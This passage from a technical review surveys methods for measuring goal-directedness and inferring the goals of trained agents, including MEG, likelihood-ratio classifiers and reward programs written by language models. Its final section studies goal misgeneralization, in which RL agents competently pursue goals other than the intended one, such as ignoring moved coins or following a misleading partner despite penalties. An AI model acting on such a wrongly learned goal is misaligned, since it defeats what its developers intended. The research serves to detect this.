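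The 940 to 1 result for the direct path is more robust, since the observer would have to allow about 3,800 goals to bring the odds down to even. The wall-following result depends more on which goals the observer allows. Orseau and colleagues remark that someone might describe this figure as wanting to avoid walls, but none of the four goals involves walls. If the observer allowed any reward, Armstrong and Mindermann's reward of 1 for whatever the agent does would explain every path perfectly, so the comparison would depend entirely on the prior over rewards.

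The set of device hypotheses can also be too broad. Orseau and colleagues consider counting every computer program as a possible device, with shorter programs more probable. But some of these programs take a goal and plan how to reach it, so every agent is also a device with a slightly longer description. The length of the planning program therefore sets an upper limit on the odds in favor of an agent, no matter how long the observer watches.

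A prior that also penalizes slow programs weakens this limit, because planning takes time. But it may also make almost anything look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for the time its own planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by counting the length of the goal's description twice, but the observer can't tell from the behaviour how large the correction should be.

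*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because it depends on how well a system fits the formal model someone chose for it. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree, since they call their probability subjective. So a claim such as "99.9% likely to be an agent" means little without a list of the goals and reflexes it was based on.

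### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the device with a simpler rival, a policy that picks every action with equal probability. Their maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the measure behind the earlier example of the mouse that scored 0.19. For a policy π and a reward R, it is

MEG(π, R) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/|A|))],

where π_β is the maximum causal entropy policy for R, |A| is the number of actions, and the average is over the behaviour of π. The score is the logarithm of the odds for the best-fitting goal-directed policy over random choice. It runs from zero for a random policy to log |A| per decision for a policy that always takes the only optimal action.

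MacDermott and colleagues let β be negative, so an agent that reliably minimizes reward scores as high as one that reliably maximizes it. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this can give reward-minimizing agents a negative score.

If the observer doesn't know the reward, MEG takes the highest score over a whole class of rewards. MacDermott and colleagues used a neural network to represent the reward of each state and adjusted it together with β until the predictions stopped improving. Unlike Orseau and colleagues' calculation, this search has no penalty for considering more rewards, so the score depends heavily on the choice of class. If rewards can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful.

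Limiting rewards to states avoids that result, but a reflex can still score as goal-directed. Suppose a figure circles clockwise through a block of four open squares. A reward on each of these squares predicts that the figure will stay in the block but not which way it will turn, so the MEG score is 0.69 per step, half the maximum. No reward on squares can do better, because a preference that favours the clockwise move in one corner favours the anticlockwise move in the opposite corner. The figure therefore scores as moderately goal-directed, although a device model would predict its moves almost perfectly after a few laps.

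In the windy gridworld described earlier, the true reward was 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff squares and −1 everywhere else. MacDermott and colleagues scored each policy twice, first with this reward and then by searching for the reward that best fit the policy.

| Policy | MEG, true reward | MEG, best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
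| ε-greedy, ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |

For the optimal policy, the search should have found an answer that scored at least as high as the true reward, so it must have missed the best one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm gives only a lower bound.

The second row is more worrying because an agent that pursued the true reward but made errors at a rate of 0.1 scored only 2.4 for that reward, while some other reward scored 26.1. The two rewards can't differ only by potential shaping or scale, since those changes don't affect the score. The likely cause is that the rationality model doesn't match the agent's errors. An ε-greedy agent is as likely to step off a cliff by mistake as to make a harmless detour, but a maximum causal entropy agent makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose. Fitting the falls therefore requires a low β, which makes the model predict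 the other moves badly. An observer who chose the reward with the highest MEG would conclude that the agent was strongly goal-directed but would be wrong about its goal.

In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each size.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, true reward | MEG, best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
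| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell as the task became easier, since more policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The search still found high-scoring rewards because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares. A reward for only those squares predicted its path better than the reward it was optimal for. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the general problem with a mouse that might want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or only to stop being hungry.

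MEG has a similar difficulty with intermediate goals. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some earlier variable, it scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. For example, if an agent can influence next week's events only through tomorrow's, it counts as at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's events as towards next week's.

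A low score is also ambiguous, because the agent may not be pursuing the reward or may be unable to get it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures an agent's abilities separately, then compares its performance with what it would achieve by using them fully. A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Partly because of the same ambiguity, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that researchers should examine an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

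### Xu and Rivera's likelihood ratio

Both methods above require solving a planning problem for each reward they consider. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed training a classifier instead. They define three ways to generate a policy:

- Choose an action at random in every state.
- Give every state or transition a random reward, then find a near-optimal policy.
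- Give only a few states or transitions a substantial reward, then find a near-optimal policy. These sparse rewards should favour policies that look further ahead.

The goal-directedness of a policy is the probability of generating it from a random reward, divided by the probability of generating it by choosing actions at random. A researcher can also use sparse rewards in the numerator, or compare sparse rewards with dense ones.

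Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a large environment, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies in two of these ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from optimizing a reward, then by Bayes' rule the ratio is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 gives a goal-directedness of 9. The measure shows whether the policy resembles those that optimizing a reward tends to produce, but it doesn't identify a particular goal.

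Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always choose to stay put. Optimal policies stayed in the same state less often than random ones, and this was the best clue for telling them apart. The next best was the number of other states within reach. The task became much harder when they made the transitions random too. They computed optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards, and the most common policy appeared only one to three times. In such an environment almost any policy is optimal for some reward, so a policy's optimality for some reward is hardly evidence that the agent has a goal.

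Their test on trained policies used Taxi, a simulated world with 500 states in which a taxi collects a passenger and drops them off. They trained 50 policies with Q-learning on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, then trained 40 classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The classifiers did well, with a test loss below 0.2, compared with about 0.69 for guessing.

However, the classifiers did not behave as expected on new policies. They rated policies trained on Taxi's own reward as typical of dense rewards, although that reward is fairly sparse. A separate set of classifiers, trained to distinguish policies optimized for a reward from random ones, rated Taxi policies as strongly goal-directed after only ten episodes of training, compared with 10,000 for the policies above.

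Xu and Rivera then damaged some policies by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the ratings barely changed. They also swapped north with south and east with west in the policies' actions, and the ratings stayed the same. The swaps did not change how often the taxi stayed put, and Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring something like that instead of coherent pursuit of a reward. They describe the Taxi results as inconclusive, but the swap test is fairly strong evidence against these particular classifiers, because a useful measure of goal-directedness should change when every move is reversed.

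They also fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B to predict either every token or only a few random ones, then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of copy apart from their internal activations. The classifiers still worked on a different set of maths problems. The training method therefore leaves a detectable trace, but predicting fewer tokens is only loosely analogous to having a distant goal.

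Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of looking for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier given only the weights could not predict which task a network had learned. They argue that networks do not encode their goals directly. But running each network on examples from both tasks would probably show which one it had learned, so the experiment may only show that this kind of classifier is bad at extracting this information from weights.

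### A large network that acts competently by reflex

A hypothetical network has 4.8 million parameters, like Brown and Young's networks, and always makes the same move in a given state. In nine states out of ten, that move is the best of four for some simple goal. The network doesn't plan, and its weights amount to a very long list of fixed responses.

If the device explanations use only the grid world's 24 contexts, the method of Orseau and colleagues would almost certainly classify this network as an agent, because such simple rules couldn't reproduce its competence. With a richer set of devices, the result would depend on how long the observer watched. Explaining the network by its goal gives a negative log-likelihood of about 0.43 per step, because the goal doesn't predict the network's errors. A complete copy of the network predicts every move, but describing it adds a penalty of 3.3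 million, even at one bit per weight. The goal is therefore the better explanation for more than seven million steps. After that, its total negative log-likelihood exceeds the penalty for the copy, and the method would classify the network as a device. A list of the network's habits, being shorter than a complete copy, would change the classification sooner.

MEG would give the network a high score. If the three other moves were all worse than the best move by the same margin in every state, the score would be 0.95 per step out of a possible 1.39. A planner with the same action probabilities would get the same score, however long the observer watched, because MEG does not include a reflex as an alternative explanation.

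Xu and Rivera's ratio should also be high if calculated exactly, since optimizing a reward is far more likely to produce such a policy than choosing actions at random. They argue loosely that short-sighted policies would score low, but this network's moves lead to distant rewards even though it doesn't look ahead. In practice, their classifiers might base the rating on how often the network stays put.

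So all three methods would probably describe the network as goal-directed, at least at first. That description is reasonable for predicting the network's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the network represents a goal or plans to reach it. The description also applies only to the situations the observer has watched. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two nearly identical policies can get very different MEG scores if one different action at the start sends them to different parts of the environment.

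Changing the environment is a better test. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour after such a change, while a spurious one should fail, though they leave testing this to future work. Researchers have also used the agent-or-device comparison to define goal misgeneralization, which requires an agent to stay competent in new situations. For example, if someone blocks a network's usual route and it finds another way to the same place, the goal explanation predicts the new route, which a list of the network's past moves would not. But a large network may also have learned a fixed response to blocked routes, so the observer should choose changes that were absent from training.

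## When the true goal is missing from the hypotheses

Every posterior over goals depends on which goals the observer lists. Orseau and colleagues considered four possible goals for their figure, one for each balloon. If its goal had been something else, Bayes' rule would still have divided all the probability among those four. A goal that isn't on the list has a prior probability of zero, and no amount of data can raise that probability.

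### Near certainty about the wrong goal

Suppose a trained agent chooses between a cross and a ring 100 times. In each pair one object is red and the other blue, and the agent always takes the red one. An analyst who hasn't thought of colour considers only two goals, "crosses" and "rings". The analyst gives each a prior of 0.5 and assumes that the agent takes its preferred shape with probability 0.9.

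In 60 of the pairs, the red object happens to be the cross. Each cross the agent takes multiplies the odds of "crosses" by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each ring divides them by 9. The final odds are 9²⁰ to 1, about 12 billion billion to 1. Their natural logarithm is 20 ln 9, or about 44 nats.

Yet "crosses" predicts the agent's choices worse than a coin flip does.

| Model of the agent | Average log-likelihood per choice |
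|---|---|
| Wants rings, takes them with probability 0.9 | −1.42 |
| Wants crosses, takes them with probability 0.9 | −0.98 |
| Coin flip | −0.69 |
| Wants crosses, takes them with probability 0.6 | −0.67 |
| Wants red objects, takes them with probability 0.9 | −0.11 |

The posterior doesn't show this because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which removes any misfit that the hypotheses share. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the highest average log-likelihood, which is also the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the agent's true choice probabilities. Its log-odds over the runner-up grow by the difference between their averages, here 0.44 nats per choice, however badly both fit.

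Chance can even decide which hypothesis the analyst favors. If the red object is a cross in half of all pairs in the long run, "crosses" and "rings" are equally bad hypotheses. But after 100 choices, the numbers of crosses and rings chosen typically differ by about 10, which gives log-odds of 22 nats. After 10,000 choices, they typically differ by about 100, which gives 220 nats. With more data, the analyst becomes more certain of whichever shape is ahead. Another batch of mazes could make the analyst just as certain of the other shape, so it helps to infer the goal separately from several batches and check whether the results agree.

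If someone adds "red objects" to the list of hypotheses, with the same probability of 0.9, it beats "crosses" by 40 ln 9, or 88 nats. The 44 nats in favour of crosses meant only that crosses were a better explanation than rings.

### Checking the winner's predictions

A predictive check compares the observed behaviour with what the winning hypothesis predicts. In *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat*, Blei makes such checks a regular step in data analysis, after computing the posterior. In the example, "crosses" predicts about 90 crosses in 100 choices, give or take 3. If that hypothesis were true, the chance of 60 or fewer crosses would be about three in a million billion, so the analyst should reject it despite its high posterior probability.

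This check stops working if the analyst also infers how reliable the agent is. If the analyst treats every reliability from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, the posterior for "crosses" falls to about 0.98, and the best-fitting reliability is 0.6. That model predicts 60 crosses, the number observed. A count by colour would still expose the problem, because colour makes no difference under the model, but the agent took the red object every time. So the analyst has to check quantities that the hypotheses leave out, such as colour, position and the previous choice.

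A hypothesis can predict an agent's behavior well and still be wrong about its goal. In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. The correct hypothesis could predict all of them, but a small error in its model of the person's plan might bring it below 99%.

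They argue that more realistic models don't always predict better, in reply to the objection that the correct goal should also predict the finer details of how the person works. For example, language models that represented the tree structure of sentences performed worse than models that treated text as a simple sequence.

A shortcut to the goal would distinguish the two hypotheses, because someone who enjoys the task would ignore it. Researchers can rarely arrange such a shortcut for a person's long-term plans, but they can easily add one to a network's maze.

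### What a list of goals can leave out

A list of goals for a trained network can be too narrow in at least four ways. The simplest is that it omits a feature, like colour in the example. Brown and Young's maze agents came to value some features that were absent from training, which an analyst would have had little reason to list. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) deliberately left out a feature. They asked people to guide a robot arm so that the coffee cup it held stayed away from their bodies, but the robot's hypotheses covered only the efficiency of the movement and the distances to a table and a laptop.

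Goals can also depend on history. If an agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, both doors end up open whichever it opens first, so a reward based only on the final state can't express the goal. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a system that writes rewards as computer programs. The system used the last state of each demonstration as its example of success, and on a two-door task it often proposed a reward that ignored the order. The demonstrations came from a scripted program rather than a trained network.

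Third, the agent's goal may change with context. Tasks in BabyAI, the maze environment that includes the two doors, come with written instructions, so the correct behaviour in the same room depends on the text. If we modelled the agent with a single reward that left out the instruction, much of this behaviour would look like error. Developers know about the instructions, but a network might also switch goals in response to something they never intended as a signal, such as the colour of the walls.

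Finally, a goal might concern the agent's input instead of the world. An agent that plays a video game could be pursuing points or a change in the digits on the screen. A list of goals that mentions only objects in the game would leave out the second possibility. The closest documented case involves a network that predicts rewards, not an agent with a goal. Michaud and colleagues trained networks to predict when a player scores in two Atari games. In Seaquest, the network relied most consistently on the score display, which changes as soon as the player scores. In Breakout, where the display changes one step late, the network relied on the ball. Removing the display made the Seaquest predictions much noisier but did not change the Breakout predictions.

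### Low β as a warning sign

Bobu and colleagues tried to detect a missing hypothesis by inferring β together with the goal. Each hypothesis was a set of weights θ on the robot's three features. As in maximum entropy IRL, the probability of a path depended exponentially on its weighted feature total, but here that total was a cost and was multiplied by β. They gave every θ the same length so that values of β could be compared. The inferred β is high for any θ that gives a person's movement a low cost. If β is low for every θ, the robot can flag that none of its hypotheses explains the movement.

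They tested this with demonstrations from 12 people. The paths started at a cupboard shelf and ended above the table.

| Aim of the demonstrations | Among the robot's hypotheses? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the right goal with a high β |
| Avoid the person | No | All goals were about equally probable, with the lowest β |
| Avoid the person, who was in a different position | No | Some paths also avoided the laptop and gave that goal a high β |
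| Stay close to the table | Yes | One demonstration gave no clear answer, but all 12 together gave the right goal |

The third row is a missed detection. The robot was confident about a feature that happened to correlate with the missing one, just as the analyst was confident about crosses. When Bobu and colleagues combined all 12 demonstrations, β fell because other people had ignored the laptop when choosing their paths.

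The last row is closer to a false alarm. The optimal path lowers the cup to the table immediately and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually. Their demonstrations therefore looked like mistakes, even though the robot's hypotheses included the correct goal.

In a separate study, another 12 people pushed the arm while it moved, to correct its path. When the relevant feature was missing, a robot that learned less from pushes with a low β ended up closer than an ordinary robot to the behaviour the experimenters had specified, and it did no worse when the feature was present.

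A low β can also come from a wrong model of planning. Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. The observer assumed that she was optimal apart from random errors, and inferred her error rate and how much she valued finishing. After six days, the observer was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the observer attributed the whole sequence to a high error rate, and its estimate of how much she cared returned almost to its starting value. An observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

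With a trained network, an observer can find out whether the apparent errors are random. A person who takes the cross 60% of the time might be careless, but a network that gives a probability of nearly 1 to its choice in every pair is following some rule. In the red-object example, a perfect description of the network would have an average log-likelihood of zero, but the best account based on shape reaches only −0.67. This large gap shows that the hypotheses have missed something systematic, but not whether it is a goal, a habit or a false belief about the environment.

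### Neural rewards

One response to a missing hypothesis is to allow many more hypotheses. A neural reward, like those in adversarial IRL, can compute almost any function of its input, so the analyst doesn't have to list colours and shapes. But it can also compute strange functions that match the intended reward on the observed data.

Michaud and colleagues studied a small grid where an agent received a reward of 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. They trained a network to predict this reward from the images before and after each move. Because the agent hides the block on arrival, the network could predict the reward from whether a block was still visible, and it appeared to do this rather than detect whether the agent had reached the block. It predicted a reward close to 1 when they removed the block from the image. After they added a second block, it predicted a reward close to 0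 for an agent that had just reached the first.

Agents trained on the incorrect reward did about as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a grid with two goals, so an observer would have trouble telling from an agent's behaviour which reward it had learned. Michaud and colleagues point out that the agents would behave differently if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks. An agent trained on the incorrect reward would go to that object, which would earn it nothing under the true reward.

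Some differences between an inferred reward and the true one are harmless because they come from potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) removed shaping by searching for the potential that made a reward as simple as possible, for example by bringing most of its values close to zero. On rewards they had shaped themselves, the search recovered something close to the original, even when the shaped version looked random.

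Jenner and Gleave then applied their reshaping method to rewards that adversarial IRL had inferred from a simulated expert. These rewards assigned a separate number to every possible move in a grid of 100 squares, so the hypothesis space included the true reward. No reshaping made the inferred rewards match the true one, and Jenner and Gleave concluded that the differences were real errors. A method can therefore fail to find the true reward even when it is among the hypotheses.

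### Rewards written as programs

A program can express features, sequences and conditions, and people can read it. GRACE searches for such programs with a language model:

1. The language model looks at states from an expert and from random behaviour, then writes Python functions meant to give the expert's states higher rewards.
2. GRACE scores each function by how well it separates the two kinds of state, using the same formula as the discriminator in adversarial IRL.
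3. The language model rewrites functions, mostly the high-scoring ones, after seeing examples that they misjudged. GRACE keeps the best functions and repeats this step.
4. In some experiments, GRACE also trains an agent on the best function and adds the agent's states to the negative examples.

Sapora and colleagues first tested GRACE on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table gives the average true return of agents trained with each method. GAIL and adversarial IRL had 200 expert trajectories for each robot.

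| Robot | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL | Adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 6521 | 6512 |

GRACE did well on the first three robots, although its results for Walker varied a lot between training runs. It did worse than both alternatives on Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language model struggled with the long lists of numbers that describe that robot's state.

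The program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is less reassuring than its return. It adds up bonuses and penalties for the values of numbered state features, with comments about which values are typical of the expert, and never mentions hopping or moving forwards. Some of the comments wrongly describe a bonus for negative values of the first two features. The code subtracts twice the absolute value of each, so it penalizes negative values as much as positive ones. Readers can find this error because the reward is a program, but only if they check the code as well as the comments.

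In BabyAI, GRACE had eight demonstrations per task and GAIL had 2,000. The table shows the trained agents' success rates on some of the tasks.

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sort objects by colour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
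| Several tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Agents trained on GRACE's reward programs sometimes outperformed agents trained on the true reward, because the true reward came only at the end of the task, while GRACE's programs also rewarded progress. On every task, the programs perfectly separated the expert's states from random ones, including in trajectories GRACE hadn't seen. Yet agents trained on them succeeded at the matching-door task less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward. In the sorting task, the programs sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both objects, wherever they landed. Random behaviour probably contains few near misses of this kind, and Sapora and colleagues say that adding one as a negative example easily fixes such errors.

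The third test used human demonstrations of three tasks in an Android phone's clock app, with 8 to 12 demonstrations per task. GRACE's programs again separated the examples perfectly. Sapora and colleagues trained agents on these programs in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone environment, and report a training curve averaged over the three tasks instead of a success rate for each.

Of the three tests, only MuJoCo is likely to have used trained networks as demonstrators. GRACE's program for MuJoCo also looks less like a description of a goal than its programs for the other two tests.

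### Why a larger space identifies less

Adding hypotheses makes it more likely that several of them fit equally well. Suppose the red-seeking agent only sees red crosses and blue rings. If the list contains "crosses" and "rings", the posterior settles on crosses. If it also contains "red objects" and "red crosses", three goals predict the same choices. With equal priors, each ends up with a probability of one third, however long the analyst watches. The analyst is less certain, but now knows that these mazes can't distinguish the three goals and has a reason to build ones with blue crosses and red rings.

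A prior that favours simple goals can break such ties, but it may favour the wrong goal. Suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves its prior, and the true goal takes 20 more bits to describe than a simpler alternative. The true goal then starts at odds of about a million to 1 against. Each choice that has probability 0.9 under the true goal and 0.1 under the simpler one multiplies the true goal's odds by 9, so seven such choices are enough to put it ahead. If every choice is equally probable under both goals, the simpler one stays ahead.

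Large spaces of programs have the same problem. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, represent a robot task as a program that produces goals, ordered subgoals and constraints, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A vision-language model proposes programs, and a planner helps score how rational the demonstration would be under each one. With one demonstration, their robot's success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than with methods in which a vision-language model planned without this scoring. With three demonstrations, it was 28 points higher. They warn that many programs can describe the same demonstration, so the search can't single one out without a prior. They use the vision-language model as a prior over what people usually want.

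GRACE depends on similar knowledge. In its timer task, the negative examples came from other apps, so a program that only recognized the clock app could have separated them from the demonstrations. Instead, GRACE's program compares the digits on the screen with the time in the instruction, probably because the language model has learned what people use timers for. This knowledge helps when the demonstrator is a person. But a trained network might have learned only to open the timer tab, and if its demonstrations happened to end with the right digits, the language model could still write the same program.

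## Agents that learned the wrong goal

A network can earn nearly all the available reward in training and still learn a different goal, which it then pursues competently in new situations. A method that returns the training reward has failed to identify such an agent's goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

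Langosco and colleagues trained a network with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. They then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. This is a little surprising, because an agent that ignored the coin in those levels would lose at most 2% of its average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy can get close to the best average reward and still pursue the wrong goal. It also proves that this can't happen if the policy comes close to minimizing its worst-case expected regret. In grid worlds, training on randomly varied levels produced agents with the wrong goal, while regret-based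 methods were more robust.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. Agents trained with the coin fixed at the end earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so when the coin was moved, they probably collected it only if it was in their path. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than they estimated an agent that couldn't see it would, so getting the coin may have been a small part of its goal.

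### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training helped only partly, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It followed colour, whereas Brown and Young's maze agents generally relied more on shape. The training task did not favour either feature, so the preference must have come from the network and the training algorithm.

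In a third environment, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests. Each chest it opened earned a reward and used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

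### An actor and a critic that disagree

PPO trains an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues checked whether the CoinRun agent's critic had learned the same goal as its actor. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

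They then changed the end wall so the agent could walk through it. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, the agent kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An actor that maximized this estimate would have stayed at the peak or returned to it.

If an observer tried to save computation by using the critic's estimates as the action values in inverse planning, they would conclude in this case that the agent's goal was the wall, although its behaviour shows otherwise.

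### A definition that includes inverse reinforcement learning

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using the agent-or-device comparison of Orseau and colleagues. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is, on average, more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. This definition includes Bayesian IRL, because the agent hypothesis also gives a posterior over rewards.

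The test of the definition used scripted paths through a grid of 400 squares. Each accessible square was a possible goal, and so was "wherever the goal is now". The table gives the negative log-likelihood of the paths under each hypothesis, where a lower value means a better fit.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
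| Straight to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the goal after it has moved | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The comparison separates purposeful paths from aimless ones, but it can't show whether the agent is pursuing the right goal or the wrong one. That requires the posterior over rewards, which Langosco and colleagues didn't report. They also didn't apply the calculation to their trained networks. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define.

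Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

### Following a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues' clearest example is an agent that has to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. The agent gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere, loses reward for visiting a wrong one, and can observe its past rewards. In training, it sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order but might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

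Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following the partner as its penalties accumulated, and it scored far worse than a random policy, though it still moved skilfully around obstacles. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they classify as a loss of capability.

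"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" describes an agent that followed its partner to spheres in the wrong order, despite being penalized, and concludes that the agent's goal was to follow its partner. But an agent that wanted to visit the spheres in the right order, and was certain that its partner knew the order, would take the same path. The real agent had never met a misleading partner in training, although the penalties gave it evidence that something was wrong. Testing it with a partner that wandered without visiting any spheres would help to separate the two explanations, because only an agent whose goal was to follow would have a reason to go along.

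Researchers had built this agent for another purpose and had not designed it to fail in this way. Shah and colleagues designed many of their other examples to fail, and they caution that such examples are little evidence of how common the problem is.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as a diagnostic

An analyst could use IRL to look for a wrong goal in four steps:

1. List the candidate rewards, including rivals that would have earned as much in training.
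2. Fit each candidate to the agent's behaviour in training levels, and record how reliably the agent acts on it.
3. Change the levels so that the candidates call for different moves, then fit each one again.
4. Compare the two sets of results.

Suppose the candidate goals for an agent trained on CoinRun are "get the coin" and "reach the end wall", each with a prior of 0.5. In training levels the coin is next to the wall, so we can treat every step as equally probable under both goals. The odds are therefore still even after ten thousand steps, though we can still learn from these steps how reliably the agent moves towards the coin and wall.

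The analyst then moves the coin and records the agent taking twelve steps to the right just after passing it. An agent heading for the wall would take such a step with probability 0.9, while one that wanted the coin would take it with probability 0.25, perhaps to get around an obstacle. Each step adds ln(0.9/0.25), or 1.28 nats, of evidence for the wall. Twelve steps add 15.4 nats, which makes the odds about 4.7 million to 1.

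Twelve steps from a single level, like the repeated habits described earlier, may provide little more evidence than one step, which gives odds of only 3.6 to 1. Taking one step from each of twelve different levels is safer.

The ten thousand training steps can also mislead the analyst. If the analyst's model puts the wall slightly further away than the coin, each step may be slightly more probable under one goal than the other. A difference of 0.1% per step, always in the same direction, adds up to 10 nats, about two thirds of the evidence from the decisive steps. The analyst should check that the odds stay even in the training levels.

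The likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.25 also depend on the rationality model. Langosco and colleagues used a discount of 0.999, so with a coin worth 10, stepping away from a nearby coin and back reduces the discounted return by only about 0.02. Suppose reaching the wall is also worth 10 under the rival goal, and the agent can only move left or right. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational would then draw these conclusions from twelve steps to the right.

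| Assumed β | Evidence per step, in nats | Odds for the wall after twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 120 to 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 26 billion to 1 |

β changes the strength of the evidence enormously but not its direction. Fitting β on the training levels would narrow the range, provided that the agent is as reliable in the changed levels.

### Candidates that still tie

A third candidate, "keep moving right", predicts the same twelve steps as "reach the end wall". If all three have equal priors, these two each end up with a probability of almost one half. More levels with moved coins wouldn't help distinguish between them.

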